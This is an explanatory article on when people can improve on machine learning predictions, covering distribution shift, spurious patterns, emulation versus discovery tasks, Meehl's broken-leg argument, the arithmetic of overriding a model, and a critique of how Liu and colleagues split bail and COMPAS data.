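# When people can correct machine learning models: hard prediction tasks, spurious patterns and distribution shift

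## Background: teams of people and models, and data that changes

Machine learning models predict outcomes such as disease, loan default and re-arrest by finding regularities in past cases. In courts, hospitals and banks, a person often sees the prediction and makes the final decision. When a person decides after seeing a model's prediction, or after training with the model's help, researchers call the two a human-AI team. They measure whether such teams decide better than the person or the model alone. The result depends largely on whether the new cases resemble the ones the model learned from.

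Before trial, an American judge decides whether to release a defendant on bail, and a model can estimate the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) used US Department of Justice records to test how well a model trained only on defendants aged 25 and over predicts outcomes for younger ones. The model used seven attributes, including age, prior arrests and type of offense, and its accuracy was about 10% lower for defendants under 25 than for the older ones.

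### Data that changes

A model learns from a training set, and researchers measure its accuracy on a test set of cases they held back. They usually create the two sets with a random split of one dataset, so both have roughly the same mix of ages, records and outcomes. Every test case is then in-distribution, meaning it comes from the same population as the training data. The 20-year-old is out-of-distribution because he comes from a different population, and no random split of the records of defendants aged 25 and over could have put him in the test set. The measured accuracy would hold for defendants in that age group but might not hold for him.

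Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. If X is the inputs (age, record, offense) and Y is the outcome, their joint distribution factors as P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X), and either factor can change. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) gives the standard names. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same, and concept drift, or concept shift, is a change in P(Y | X) while P(X) stays the same. If the police start to arrest more people for drug offenses, the distribution of inputs changes. If the court starts to send text reminders before hearings, the inputs stay the same but fewer defendants miss their date, so a model trained on earlier cases overstates the risk.

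Monitoring software can catch some of these changes by comparing incoming inputs with the training inputs and raising an alarm when they diverge. But it cannot detect a change in P(Y | X) from the inputs alone, however much the change reduces accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) checked this on a detector for models of tabular data by scrambling the outcome labels and leaving the inputs untouched. Accuracy collapsed, but the detector stayed at its baseline except on one dataset, where the alarm rose only because the sampling had slightly disturbed the inputs. A court clerk who has heard about the text reminders knows about a change that the detector cannot pick up.

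The 20-year-old is hard to classify under this scheme. A monitor would flag him because his age alone makes him unfamiliar. But the training data include no one his age, so they can't be used to check whether the relation between record and risk is different at that age. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined when new inputs fall outside the range of the old ones. The model still returns a prediction for him, based on what it learned about older people.

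Larger models can have this weakness too, not just the simple linear models in the bail experiment. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) tested a large pretrained model for tables on nine datasets with real shifts and found limited robustness where the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed. XGBoost, an older method based on decision trees, performed better under both kinds of shift.

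Accuracy falls partly because some of what a model learns is spurious. A spurious pattern predicts the answer in the training data but has no stable connection to it, so it can fail on other data. The best-known example in this literature comes from *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020), which used 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half came from the travel site TripAdvisor, and online workers wrote the other half about stays they had only imagined. A simple model told the two kinds of review apart with 86% accuracy, and it counted the word "Chicago" as one sign of deception.

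*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for this. The workers were writing about hotels in Chicago, and people who invent a stay tend to name the city, whereas a real guest would name a street or neighborhood. The first reason is an accident of the dataset, while the second reflects how people write fake reviews. In reviews of Boston hotels, the word "Chicago" would be useless, but vagueness about place might still indicate a fake. The random split could not separate the two effects, because every review in the test set was also about a Chicago hotel.

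### What teams usually achieve

A human-AI team aims for complementary performance, which means doing better than either the person or the model alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition as L(team) < min{L(human), L(model)}, where L is the error on a given set of cases. They object that a poor judge and a poor model can meet the condition by having slightly lower error together than either has alone. They also note that nobody can compute it until the true outcomes are known, and that current formulations don't address whether a team that meets it today will still meet it after the data shift.

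Liu and colleagues summarize a dozen or so earlier studies as showing that help from a model improves people's performance, but that the team seldom outperforms the model alone in challenging prediction tasks. Tan's *Towards Human-Centered Explanations of AI Predictions* reports a deception detection experiment in which people without help judged 51.1% of hotel reviews correctly, hardly better than chance. The most effective form of help, which showed them the model's prediction and a statement of its accuracy, raised this to 74.6%. The model alone scored 87%, so the participants would have done better to copy its prediction every time.

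The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A positive g means the team performed better.

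| Comparison | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of person and model | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, where the person alone beats the model | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where the model alone beats the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

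Decision tasks, such as bail decisions, require a choice from a fixed set of options and supplied about 85% of the effect sizes. Creation tasks involve producing open-ended content such as text or images. The gain on creation tasks is not distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two types of task is significant. Neither explanations of the model's predictions nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference. The +0.64 estimate may be somewhat inflated, since tests found signs of publication bias in it but not in the comparison with the better partner.

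The result depended most on whether people or the model did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by one research group, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and a model with the same accuracy, 73%, on different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the model, which is worse than the model alone. On pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the model, which is better than either alone. The proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the model. This fits the figures, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

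Later work qualifies the average without overturning it. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the human oversight of AI systems, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, analysed alone, show no clear loss or gain. A much larger successor, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, suggests that this was not the start of an improvement. Its AI agents searched the literature on generative AI and had extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers by late October 2026. Teams did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, but worse than the better of the two partners working alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on just 171 effect sizes, because most of the experiments never measured the model by itself. Results were better in experiments that gave the person and the model different parts of the task, though this is an association across studies. The review excludes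 simple predictive models, such as bail-risk scores.

A more serious challenge concerns how the experiments were set up. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers and found that the typical study gave participants a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback. Where participants saw explanations but no outcomes, teams did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.31). Where they saw both, the estimate was +0.3, based on 24 effect sizes, with an interval that includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback on purpose, so the difference could have other causes. Even so, people can hardly learn when a model fails if nobody tells them when it has failed. Bail is a poor setting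 for this kind of learning, because the outcome can take months to arrive and never arrives for defendants who stay in jail.

People can still have useful information that models lack, at least in medical diagnosis. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups that mixed people and models were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and models make different errors that cancel out. Those groups pooled separate judgments, whereas in the usual team one person is given a model's prediction and can overrule it. The usual team's problem may be how that person combines what they know with the prediction.

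Vaccaro and colleagues coded each experiment in their meta-analysis for task, participants, type of AI and several other features, but not for whether the test cases resembled the training data. Their result on relative strength still suggests how unfamiliar data might matter. In the bail data of Liu and colleagues, the model was 68.4% accurate on familiar defendants, compared with 60.9% for unaided people. If the model's accuracy fell by about 10% on unfamiliar defendants and people's accuracy held steady, the model would lose most or all of its lead, and the task would move closer to the conditions under which teams have gained.

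### What "hard" means

Predicting bail outcomes and labeling bird pictures differ in where the correct answer comes from. Lai and colleagues distinguished emulation tasks from discovery tasks, and much of this literature now uses their distinction. In an emulation task, human judgment defines the correct answer, and the model's job is to imitate it. An object in a picture is a chair because people call it a chair. In a discovery task, outside events determine the answer, such as whether a defendant appears in court, regardless of what anyone predicted. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, adds the examples of a tweet's popularity and a medical treatment's effect.

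A "hard" or "challenging" task here means a discovery task. Liu and colleagues conclude that people are far from perfect at such tasks, and that researchers cannot get correct labels by asking a crowd, since the crowd does not know them. A task can be laborious, or need years of training, and still be emulation. Lai and colleagues treat emulation and discovery as the ends of a continuum, on which a model that emulates experts may lead a novice to discoveries, and judging the tone of an English review may be hard for someone still learning English.

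The distinction between emulation and discovery affects what a person can contribute. In emulation, a person who sees a wrong prediction can tell that it is wrong. People set the upper limit of performance there, and *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of the experiments, concludes that such tasks are better suited to automation than to studying assisted decisions. In a yes-or-no discovery task, knowing that the model is wrong means knowing the answer, and the person doesn't know it. The distinction is also relevant to the main exception that Liu and colleagues mention, an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which teams did beat the model. One of its tasks was judging the sentiment of beer and Amazon reviews, which is close to emulation.

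### The hypothesis

Chen and colleagues prove that complementary performance in a discovery task is impossible unless the person brings some knowledge of their own. They assume that the prediction is the best the model can offer for a given input, and that any explanation comes from the model alone. Given the input and the model, the explanation is then statistically independent of the true answer, so it adds no information about that answer beyond what the prediction already uses. A person with no ideas about the task can do no better than copy the prediction, and the team at best equals the model. They illustrate this with an alien who sorts news articles without knowing any human language. If the word "basketball" is highlighted, the alien can learn that the model associates it with sports, but can't tell when the model is mistaken.

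That knowledge may be a theory of why things happen. Tan borrows an example from a 1998 paper by Wilson and Keil on the nature of explanation. Most people can predict that a car will start when they turn the ignition switch, but few can explain why. Someone who can explain it can probably also predict what will happen if a part of the engine breaks or goes missing. A pattern from past cases is enough while conditions stay the same, but a theory gives some idea of when the pattern should stop working. Chen and colleagues describe how a person might use a theory to judge whether the information a model uses is relevant (for example, whether a city's name is relevant to detecting lies) and whether the link the model draws between that information and the outcome makes sense.

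Suppose the model has learned that few prior arrests mean low risk. That is reasonable for 40-year-olds, who have had about two decades of adult life in which they could have been arrested. The 20-year-old has had only two years, so his short record is weaker evidence of low risk. A judge who understands why a short record is reassuring can therefore trust the model's prediction less on this point, even if the judge is no better than the model at predicting bail outcomes in general.

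The hypothesis is that people can notice when a model applies a learned pattern to cases it does not fit, so they have more to add on out-of-distribution cases than on in-distribution ones. Liu and colleagues predicted that even if teams still performed worse than the model on out-of-distribution cases, the gap would be smaller than on in-distribution cases. This depends on the person's theory of the task being right, and Chen and colleagues caution that human intuitions about a task are not always valid.

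## Judging in advance whether people have anything to add

Before running an experiment, a designer can ask what the person has that the model lacks. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, trace the gains of human-AI teams to differences in information and capability. A model that diagnoses from X-rays has only the images, for example, while a radiologist can also talk to the patient and read the medical record. Capabilities can differ even when the information is the same, because a model applies relations from its training data while a person reasons from beliefs about how the physical and social world works. Those beliefs may include a causal theory that implies when a pattern should stop holding. A person without such a theory may still make different mistakes than the model does.

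Having a person and a model who make different mistakes does little by itself to improve decisions. Suppose a model answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a person answers 60% correctly, and only their two answers are known in each case. When they disagree, the model is more likely to be right, so the best rule is to always follow the model. People's answers can help if there are several people whose votes can outweigh the model's, or if something about the case indicates which answer is more likely to be right. The groups in the Max Planck Society's diagnosis study had several people's votes, but a judge with one risk score needs that kind of information about the case.

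The easiest advantage to check for is information that people have and the model lacks, because the designer can list the model's inputs. In an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, a model estimated property prices from a table of data, and participants also saw a photograph of each property. The photographs helped teams of a person and the model do better than either alone.

### The broken leg

The classic argument for overriding a formula comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared clinicians' judgment with statistical prediction. In his example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the movies tonight, but a clinician knows he has just broken his leg. The formula does not take this into account, so the clinician can confidently predict that he will stay home. According to the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl*, the example works because a broken leg is objective,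 easy to establish and strongly correlated with staying home. Meehl thought mental health professionals rarely have evidence this clear, and so can rarely justify setting aside a valid prediction.

The record supported Meehl. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, by Pollock, quotes him as saying that in all but one of the studies he reviewed, the outcome was success in training or schooling, a return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis, all of which are discovery tasks. Pollock notes that by the time of the 1996 preface there were 136 studies, and no more than 5% of them favored the clinician.

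Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl returned to the broken leg example in 1989. They accepted that a clinician who detects a rare fact may beat the formula, but they found that people are more accurate overall when they rely on the formula alone. Their explanation, which CogSci Summaries quotes, is that "clinicians apparently identify too many 'exceptions'" when left to their own judgment. Almost every case has something unusual about it. A defendant may have a new job or a sick mother, or may seem sincere, and any of these can look like a reason to override the formula.

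People with extra information don't necessarily predict better than a formula. In 1966 Jack Sawyer compared clinicians with formulas, including in studies where the clinicians had material that the formula lacked, such as interviews, and still found no evidence that the clinicians did better. So a designer has to show that the judge will know facts the model doesn't, and that those facts are reliable and would change the prediction by a lot. A judge who learns that a defendant will be in surgery on the court date has such a fact. An impression that the defendant is sincere is closer to what Sawyer's clinicians had.

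Distribution shift may be a better setting for the argument than the individual cases Meehl had in mind. A court's text reminders are easy to check and change the risk for every defendant, so a clerk who knows about them can adjust a whole group of predictions without looking for individual exceptions. Language models can also miss variables that matter. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that established corrections deal only with shifts in variables that a model can pick up from the text, and that the variables it misses can distort both its training and its evaluation. The paper derives a bound on this effect, which also gives an estimate of how much the missing variables matter when the true outcomes in the new setting are known.

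### Why a theory can reach further than a correlation

Many curves fit the past cases equally well but diverge outside the range of those cases. A theory narrows the choice because it describes the process that produced the data.

Some invented numbers illustrate the case of the 20-year-old defendant. Suppose arrests happen at random at a steady yearly rate λ, so the chance of a clean record after t adult years is e^(−λt). Let λ be 0.2 for high-risk people and 0.02 for low-risk people. After 20 years, 67% of the low-risk people still have a clean record, but only about 2% of the high-risk people do, so a clean record at 38 multiplies the odds that someone is low-risk by about 37. After two years the figures are 96% and 67%, so a clean record at 20 multiplies the odds by only 1.4. A simple linear model trained only on older defendants gives a clean record the same weight at every age. Someone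 who understands that arrests accumulate over time can tell that this is wrong without any data on 20-year-olds.

The theory wrongly assumes that arrest rates are steady, when they tend to be higher among young adults. But doubling both rates for the 20-year-old only raises the factor from 1.4 to about 2. A rough theory can therefore show which way a prediction errs, though not exactly by how much.

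Knowing the mechanism behind a pattern is also not enough, because the person needs to know whether the conditions that produce it have changed. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) mentions a medical model that had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Medical experts became suspicious once they could see how the model used each input. The usual explanation is that hospitals gave asthmatic patients more intensive care, which lowered their risk. The experts were right about the mechanism, and their knowledge would have been vital if a hospital had used the score to decide who could go home. But as long as hospitals keep treating asthmatic patients this way, those patients do die less often, and a doctor who raised the predicted risk would make the prediction less accurate.

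Many reasonable-sounding theories are false. In *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the theory that clear, straightforward headlines attract more clicks predicted clicks relatively poorly on headlines from the website Upworthy. This is in line with an earlier analysis in which easier reading reduced clicks. The Chicago dataset of hotel reviews contains negative fakes as well as positive ones, so *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) gives the theory that fake reviews are positive because they are meant to promote a business as an example of a made-up pattern. In bail prediction, Liu and colleagues found that participants who could explore the model's explanations were more likely to fixate on age and race.

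Published research can fail in the same way. In *Literature Meets Data*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had language models read up to ten papers on a task, write hypotheses from them, and use the hypotheses to classify new examples. On the task of telling AI-written stories from human ones, accuracy was 49% to 54%, about the same as guessing. Hypotheses that the models wrote from labeled stories reached 69% to 82% on the same test sets, and revising those hypotheses using the papers lowered accuracy by almost 14 points on average. The likely reason, according to *Literature Meets Data*, is that research on AI-written text had found few features readers could recognize. A designer who expects people to contribute a theory should therefore write it down and test it on past cases first.

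### Language models that write hypotheses

Language models can generate written explanations of why an outcome occurs, which has weakened the assumption that such explanations have to come from people. That assumption was natural in the early experiments, where the bail and hotel review models counted words or weighted a few attributes and produced no explanations.

Zhou and colleagues built a method called HypoGeniC for this. A language model reads a few labeled examples and proposes hypotheses, such as that genuine reviewers are more likely to mention a birthday or a wedding. It then uses the best hypotheses to predict further training examples, one at a time. Each hypothesis i has a score

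r = (accuracy so far) + α · √(log t / n)

where t is the number of training examples seen, n is the number that have tested this hypothesis, and α sets the weight of the second term. That term gives hypotheses with few tests a chance to prove themselves. Examples that the leading hypotheses get wrong go into a separate pool, and when the pool is full the model writes new hypotheses to account for them.

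The team tested the results on hotel reviews from four cities and from different websites than the training reviews. The comparison included two smaller language models, RoBERTa and Llama-2-7B, which the team had fine-tuned by adjusting their internal weights on 200 labeled reviews.

| Method | Accuracy in-distribution | Accuracy out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 84.0% | 73.0% |
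| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 88.7% | 78.7% |
| Claude 2.1, a few examples in the prompt | 51.0% | 41.7% |
| Claude 2.1, written hypotheses | 70.0% | 74.7% |

The fine-tuned models lost 10 or 11 points of accuracy on the unfamiliar reviews, while the method using written hypotheses lost none. The same Claude model did badly without the hypotheses, so they seem to be what carried over, as one would hope of a theory. Still, Llama-2-7B was the most accurate method on both sets of reviews, despite its drop on the unfamiliar ones.

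*Literature Meets Data* combined published research with labeled examples. Across five datasets and two language models, the best combination beat the examples alone by 3.4 points on out-of-distribution data, and beat the research alone by 15.8 points. On in-distribution data, the examples alone sometimes did best. This is some evidence that sound human theory improves performance particularly on unfamiliar cases. But a language model read and applied the research, and no person was needed when the predictions were made.

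*Literature Meets Data* also tested whether such hypotheses help people. The researchers recruited 60 participants online, gave some of them three written hypotheses and gave a control group none. Each participant judged 14 texts. Accuracy at spotting AI-written stories was 58.86% without hypotheses and 73.05% with them (p = 0.01). For fake reviews, it was 57.14% without and 64.58% with (p = 0.04). Those given hypotheses reported using at least one in over 90% of their decisions. For the stories, they most often used the hypothesis that human writing is more conversational and AI writing more formal.

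These are large gains from a few sentences of advice, but the study was small, and the researchers call it a proof of concept. They chose the three hypotheses partly by how much a language model's accuracy fell without them and partly by their own judgment. The experiment compared people with and without advice, but did not test whether people working with a model do better than the model alone. That seems unlikely for fake reviews, because even with the hypotheses, participants scored well below the 87% that a simple model reached in the older deception experiment. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* reports that all four language models tested also improved when the prompt described typical features of fake reviews, but the task remained hard for them. A traditional classifier did surprisingly well, with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.88.

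A written hypothesis can be spurious too. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from speeches in the US Congress between 2005 and 2007. An earlier method had found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicts a Republican speaker. Members of the majority party say it most, though, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. A person who knows how Congress works might have noticed this, but the paper's system, ExperiGen, found it without such a person. ExperiGen uses one language model agent to propose hypotheses and another to test them statistically. The first agent suggested that the session might be a confounder, a third factor that explains the link. When the second agent controlled for the session, the phrase lost its predictive power, and in sessions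 with a Democratic majority the relation reversed.

ExperiGen's hypotheses were 85.2% accurate on unfamiliar hotel reviews, compared with 77.7% for HypoGeniC's. Data scientists rejected fewer than 5% of the accepted ExperiGen hypotheses they reviewed, compared with 20% to 25% for earlier methods. *UNMASK* (2026) automates the search for spurious patterns more directly. A language model reads unlabeled training texts and lists recurring surface features that are not logically necessary for the task, with a rule that a program can use to check each one.

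*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on artificial datasets whose true hypotheses were known. On the harder datasets, the best combination of model and method recovered only 38.8% of the true hypotheses. People may also help by judging hypotheses. The survey *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025) describes a study with more than 100 language researchers in which ideas written by a model and ranked by people received better ratings than ideas from either source alone. The ratings were for qualities such as novelty and feasibility, so they do not show that the ideas were true. Most of the language models in these experiments are several generations old, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

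Because AI systems can also form theories, a human-AI team is better justified by people's access to facts outside the data, which is harder to automate. ExperiGen could test its hypothesis about Congress because the dataset recorded the session and included a few speeches from Democratic sessions. If every speech had come from a Republican Congress, the system might have formed the same hypothesis but could not have tested it, while a person could have looked up which party held the majority that year.

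### The arithmetic of opportunity and risk

Whatever its source, the person's contribution has to show up as correct answers on cases that the model gets wrong. The share of such cases is the opportunity. The risk is the share where the model is right and the person wrong. A designer can estimate both from past cases with known outcomes, by asking people to judge them without help and comparing their answers with the model's. Here is an invented result for 100 yes-or-no cases:

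| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 48 | 22 |
| Model wrong | 12 | 18 |

The model scores 70 and the person 60. The opportunity O is 12% and the risk R is 22%, and the difference between them is the difference in accuracy:

O − R = (person's accuracy) − (model's accuracy) = −10 points

Someone who always knew which partner to believe would score 48 + 22 + 12 = 82. In the other 18 cases both partners give the same wrong answer, so choosing between them cannot help. The team could improve on those cases only if seeing the model's reasons led the person to abandon the shared answer. Tasks with more than two possible answers leave more room for improvement. Ferrario and colleagues point out that in such tasks the team can settle on an answer that neither partner first proposed, or average two numerical estimates.

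The two disagree in 34 cases, and the person is right in only 12 of them, or 35%. Overriding the model every time would lower the score from 70 to 60. Overriding it in a random half of the disagreements would gain 6 cases and lose 11, for a score of 65. To do better, the person must override selectively. Let s be the share of the opportunity cases in which the person overrides the model, and f the share of the risk cases. Then

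accuracy gain = s · O − f · R

If the person catches 9 of the 12 model errors and wrongly overrides 4 of the 22 correct predictions, the team scores 75. The gain is positive only if s/f is greater than R/O, which here is 22/12, or about 1.8. So a sign that prompts the person to override must appear more than about 1.8 times as often in the opportunity cases as in the risk cases. A broken leg easily meets this condition. The complaint that clinicians find too many exceptions is a complaint that f is too high.

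The accuracies alone do not determine the opportunity. If the person gets 60 cases right and the model gets 70, the opportunity can range from 0 cases, when the person also fails on every case the model gets wrong, to 30, when the person gets all of those cases right. If their errors were independent, it would be 0.6 × 30, or 18 cases. In the example it is 12, so their errors overlap more than expected by chance, which is plausible when some cases are hard for everybody.

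These shares are averages over past cases, so a judge cannot tell from them which kind the next disagreement will be. They can also hide differences between groups. Ferrario and colleagues warn that a person and a model together can do better than either alone on a whole dataset, but not for some of the people in it, so it is worth making a separate table for each group that matters, such as defendants under 25.

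### Why equal accuracy is not enough

A simpler rule of thumb is to look for tasks on which the person and the model are about equally accurate. Bansal and colleagues proposed it after reviewing earlier experiments in which explanations helped people but the model alone still did best. In one, participants predicted people's income category with 65% accuracy alone and 73% with help, while the model scored 75%. In another, the average error in estimating house prices was $331,000 for people, $232,000 for teams and $200,000 for the model. They argued that when the gap is this wide, the person may fail on nearly every case that the model fails on, and so has little chance to spot its mistakes.

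They therefore ran experiments, with 1,626 participants in all, in which people and the model had similar accuracy. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions like those in the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The researchers picked reviews so that the model would get 84% right, because people in pilot studies had scored 87% on beer and 85% on books. On the LSAT questions, the model scored 65% and people in the pilot scored 67%. Participants learned after each answer whether it was correct. On the reviews, they could earn a bonus by scoring above 90%, which was higher than they could score by copying the model.

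On all three tasks, people working with the model were more accurate than either people or the model alone. On beer reviews, people who saw the model's prediction and its confidence scored 89%, compared with 84% for the model and 82% for people working alone. Working with the model improved accuracy over people alone by about 20% in relative terms on the LSAT questions, but by only 2.2% on book reviews. Showing explanations as well as the confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong, so they tended to raise accuracy when it was right and lower it when it was wrong.

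The arithmetic shows why equal accuracy helps. Since R equals O plus the gap in accuracy, the condition for a gain becomes

s/f > 1 + gap/O

When the gap is zero, the person only needs to be somewhat better than random at choosing when to override. Liu and colleagues ask how small a gap counts as comparable for this hypothesis. Under the formula, part of the answer is that it depends on the opportunity. A gap of 10 points requires a ratio of 1.3 if the opportunity is 30%, but a ratio of 6 if it is 2%. If two equally accurate partners fail on exactly the same cases, the opportunity is zero.

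Book reviews seem to have been a mild case of this. There were few reviews that people found hard and the model got right, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that the model's errors overlapped with people's more than they did on the other tasks. They also say, somewhat inconsistently, that most people correctly judged most of the reviews the model got wrong. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the participants on book reviews said they had mostly ignored the model, compared with 11% on the LSAT questions.

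Equal accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a person can recognize the model's errors. Someone who doubts the model's reading of a beer review can reread the review, and someone who doubts its answer to an LSAT question can work through the logic, so people can override the model selectively in both tasks. Liu and colleagues ask whether the success came from this kind of task rather than from comparable accuracy, because judging sentiment is close to emulation. In bail prediction, nothing in the file shows whether the prediction is right, so a judge who is exactly as accurate as the model could still fail to improve on it.

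The selection of cases also matters. Bansal and colleagues got equal accuracy by choosing which reviews to include, but a court must take the defendants who arrive. If those defendants differ from those in the training data, the model's accuracy, the opportunity and the risk may all change. A pilot study that draws its cases from a random split will not detect these changes.

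## Splitting the data so that the test includes unfamiliar cases

A random split can make people look less useful than they are. The model has trained on every kind of case in the test set, and cases where a spurious pattern leads it to a wrong prediction are as rare in the test as in training.

An invented example shows the effect of that rarity. At one hospital, technicians put a marker on a patient's scan if a doctor already suspects a certain disease, and the marker matches the final diagnosis 95% of the time. A model learns to use only the marker. A person who ignores the marker and reads the anatomy is right 75% of the time. At a second hospital, where half the patients have the disease, the marker shows which of two machines took the scan and is unrelated to the disease. The table assumes that the person is equally accurate at both hospitals and that their mistakes are unrelated to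 the marker.

| | Random split, first hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 95% | 50% |
| Person's accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Opportunity (O) | 3.75% | 37.5% |
| Risk (R) | 23.75% | 12.5% |
| s/f needed for a gain | above 6.3 | above 0.33 |

On 200 randomly selected test cases from the first hospital, the model gets 190 right and the person gets 150, so the person scores 20 percentage points lower. At the second hospital, the same person scores 25 points higher than the same model. To improve on the model at the first hospital, the person would have to override it more than six times as often in disagreements where it is wrong as in those where it is right. At the second, overriding it in a random half of the disagreements would be enough to improve on it.

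Only 10 of the 200 cases reveal the flaw. If the person gets 8 of those 10 right, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy on such cases runs from 49% to 94%, so it is hard to distinguish skill from guessing. A participant who judges 20 of the cases has a 34% chance of seeing none where the marker is wrong. Real scans have similar artifacts. Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, mentions that researchers have used surgical markings to test how robust medical models are.

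If the two hospitals' scans were pooled and split at random, the test would still measure the model's accuracy only at hospitals it had trained on. The model could learn from the second hospital's scans to rely less on the marker, but a third hospital might have a different artifact. Similarly, a random split of bail records for all ages would put 20-year-olds in the training set. A flexible enough model could then learn from their outcomes that a short record means less at that age, which a judge with a theory of arrests could otherwise have contributed.

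### How Liu and colleagues split their data

Liu and colleagues argue that earlier experiments on human-AI teams gave the model a best-case test by splitting the data at random. Their alternative was to divide each dataset by a single attribute, train the model on one side and test it on both. They set three requirements for the attribute:

1. The division has to make sense to people. Splitting biographies by their number of punctuation marks would not.
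2. The model's accuracy has to differ between the two sides, since otherwise there is little reason to expect people to behave differently.
3. The attribute's values have to be spread smoothly enough to allow several possible cuts.

In the bail data, age met all three requirements. Gender failed the second because the model's accuracy differed by only 1% between the two sides. Prior arrests failed the third because so many defendants had the value 10 that keeping them together would have put nearly half the data on one side. Prior convictions had a similar problem. Defendants with no convictions filled the first two bins, so a cut between those bins would have separated people with identical values.

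The researchers next divided the data into ten bins of equal size, from youngest to oldest, and decided which bins the model would train on. For the bail data, they tried the five youngest bins, the bins covering ages 25 to 36, and all the bins from age 25 up. They kept the last option because it produced the largest drop in accuracy.

They then used 70% of the cases in the familiar bins to train the model and 10% to tune its settings. The remaining 20% became the in-distribution test set, and the cases in the other bins became the out-of-distribution test set. They balanced the labels in every test bin, so that half the defendants had violated the terms of their release and guessing would be right 50% of the time. They drew 180 cases from each test set for people to judge.

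They did the same for two other datasets. COMPAS contains records of 7,214 defendants, and the task is to predict whether each will reoffend within two years. BIOS contains 205,360 short online biographies, and the task is to pick the person's profession from a list of five. The accuracies below come from the cases that participants judged without help.

| Dataset | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Model's accuracy | People's accuracy |
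|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | Age 25 and over | Under 25 | 68.4% → 55.0% | 60.9% → 55.9% |
| COMPAS | Age 26 and over | Under 26 | 65.5% → 56.1% | 60.0% → 54.5% |
| BIOS | 281 characters or more | Under 281 characters | 84.1% → 76.6% | 63.5% → 68.4% |

### Problems with the procedure

Choosing the bins to maximize the drop is reasonable for a stress test, but the resulting drop doesn't indicate how much accuracy a court would typically lose. The choice of the 180 cases is harder to defend. Liu and colleagues drew the samples with five random seeds and kept the seed that gave the largest difference in the model's accuracy. With samples of this size, the difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so the largest of five independent draws would overstate the true difference by about 6 points on average, or about half the drop on the bail data. The researchers confirm in an appendix that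 the drop is larger in their samples than in the full test set, because the familiar cases they drew were easier for the model.

This selection also favors the hypothesis. The accuracy gain is the team's accuracy minus the model's on the same cases, so the gain on the familiar sample falls if the model happens to do well there, and the gain on the unfamiliar sample rises if the model happens to do badly there. The gains would then differ even if familiarity made no difference, unless people find the same cases easy and hard as the model does. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide to testing models, warns that each look at test results can influence later choices in this way. A designer can avoid the problem by choosing the bins on one part of the data and drawing the test cases only once, from another part.

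The researchers themselves raise a second criticism, that the two groups do not overlap, whereas in practice unfamiliarity is a matter of degree. They reply that unfamiliar cases very close to the familiar ones may not be interesting to study. But their split puts 24-year-olds and 18-year-olds in the same group, although a 24-year-old hardly differs from the 25-year-olds in the training data. With enough cases, reporting results for each year of age would be more informative. If unfamiliarity gives people an advantage, they should do better relative to the model as defendants get younger.

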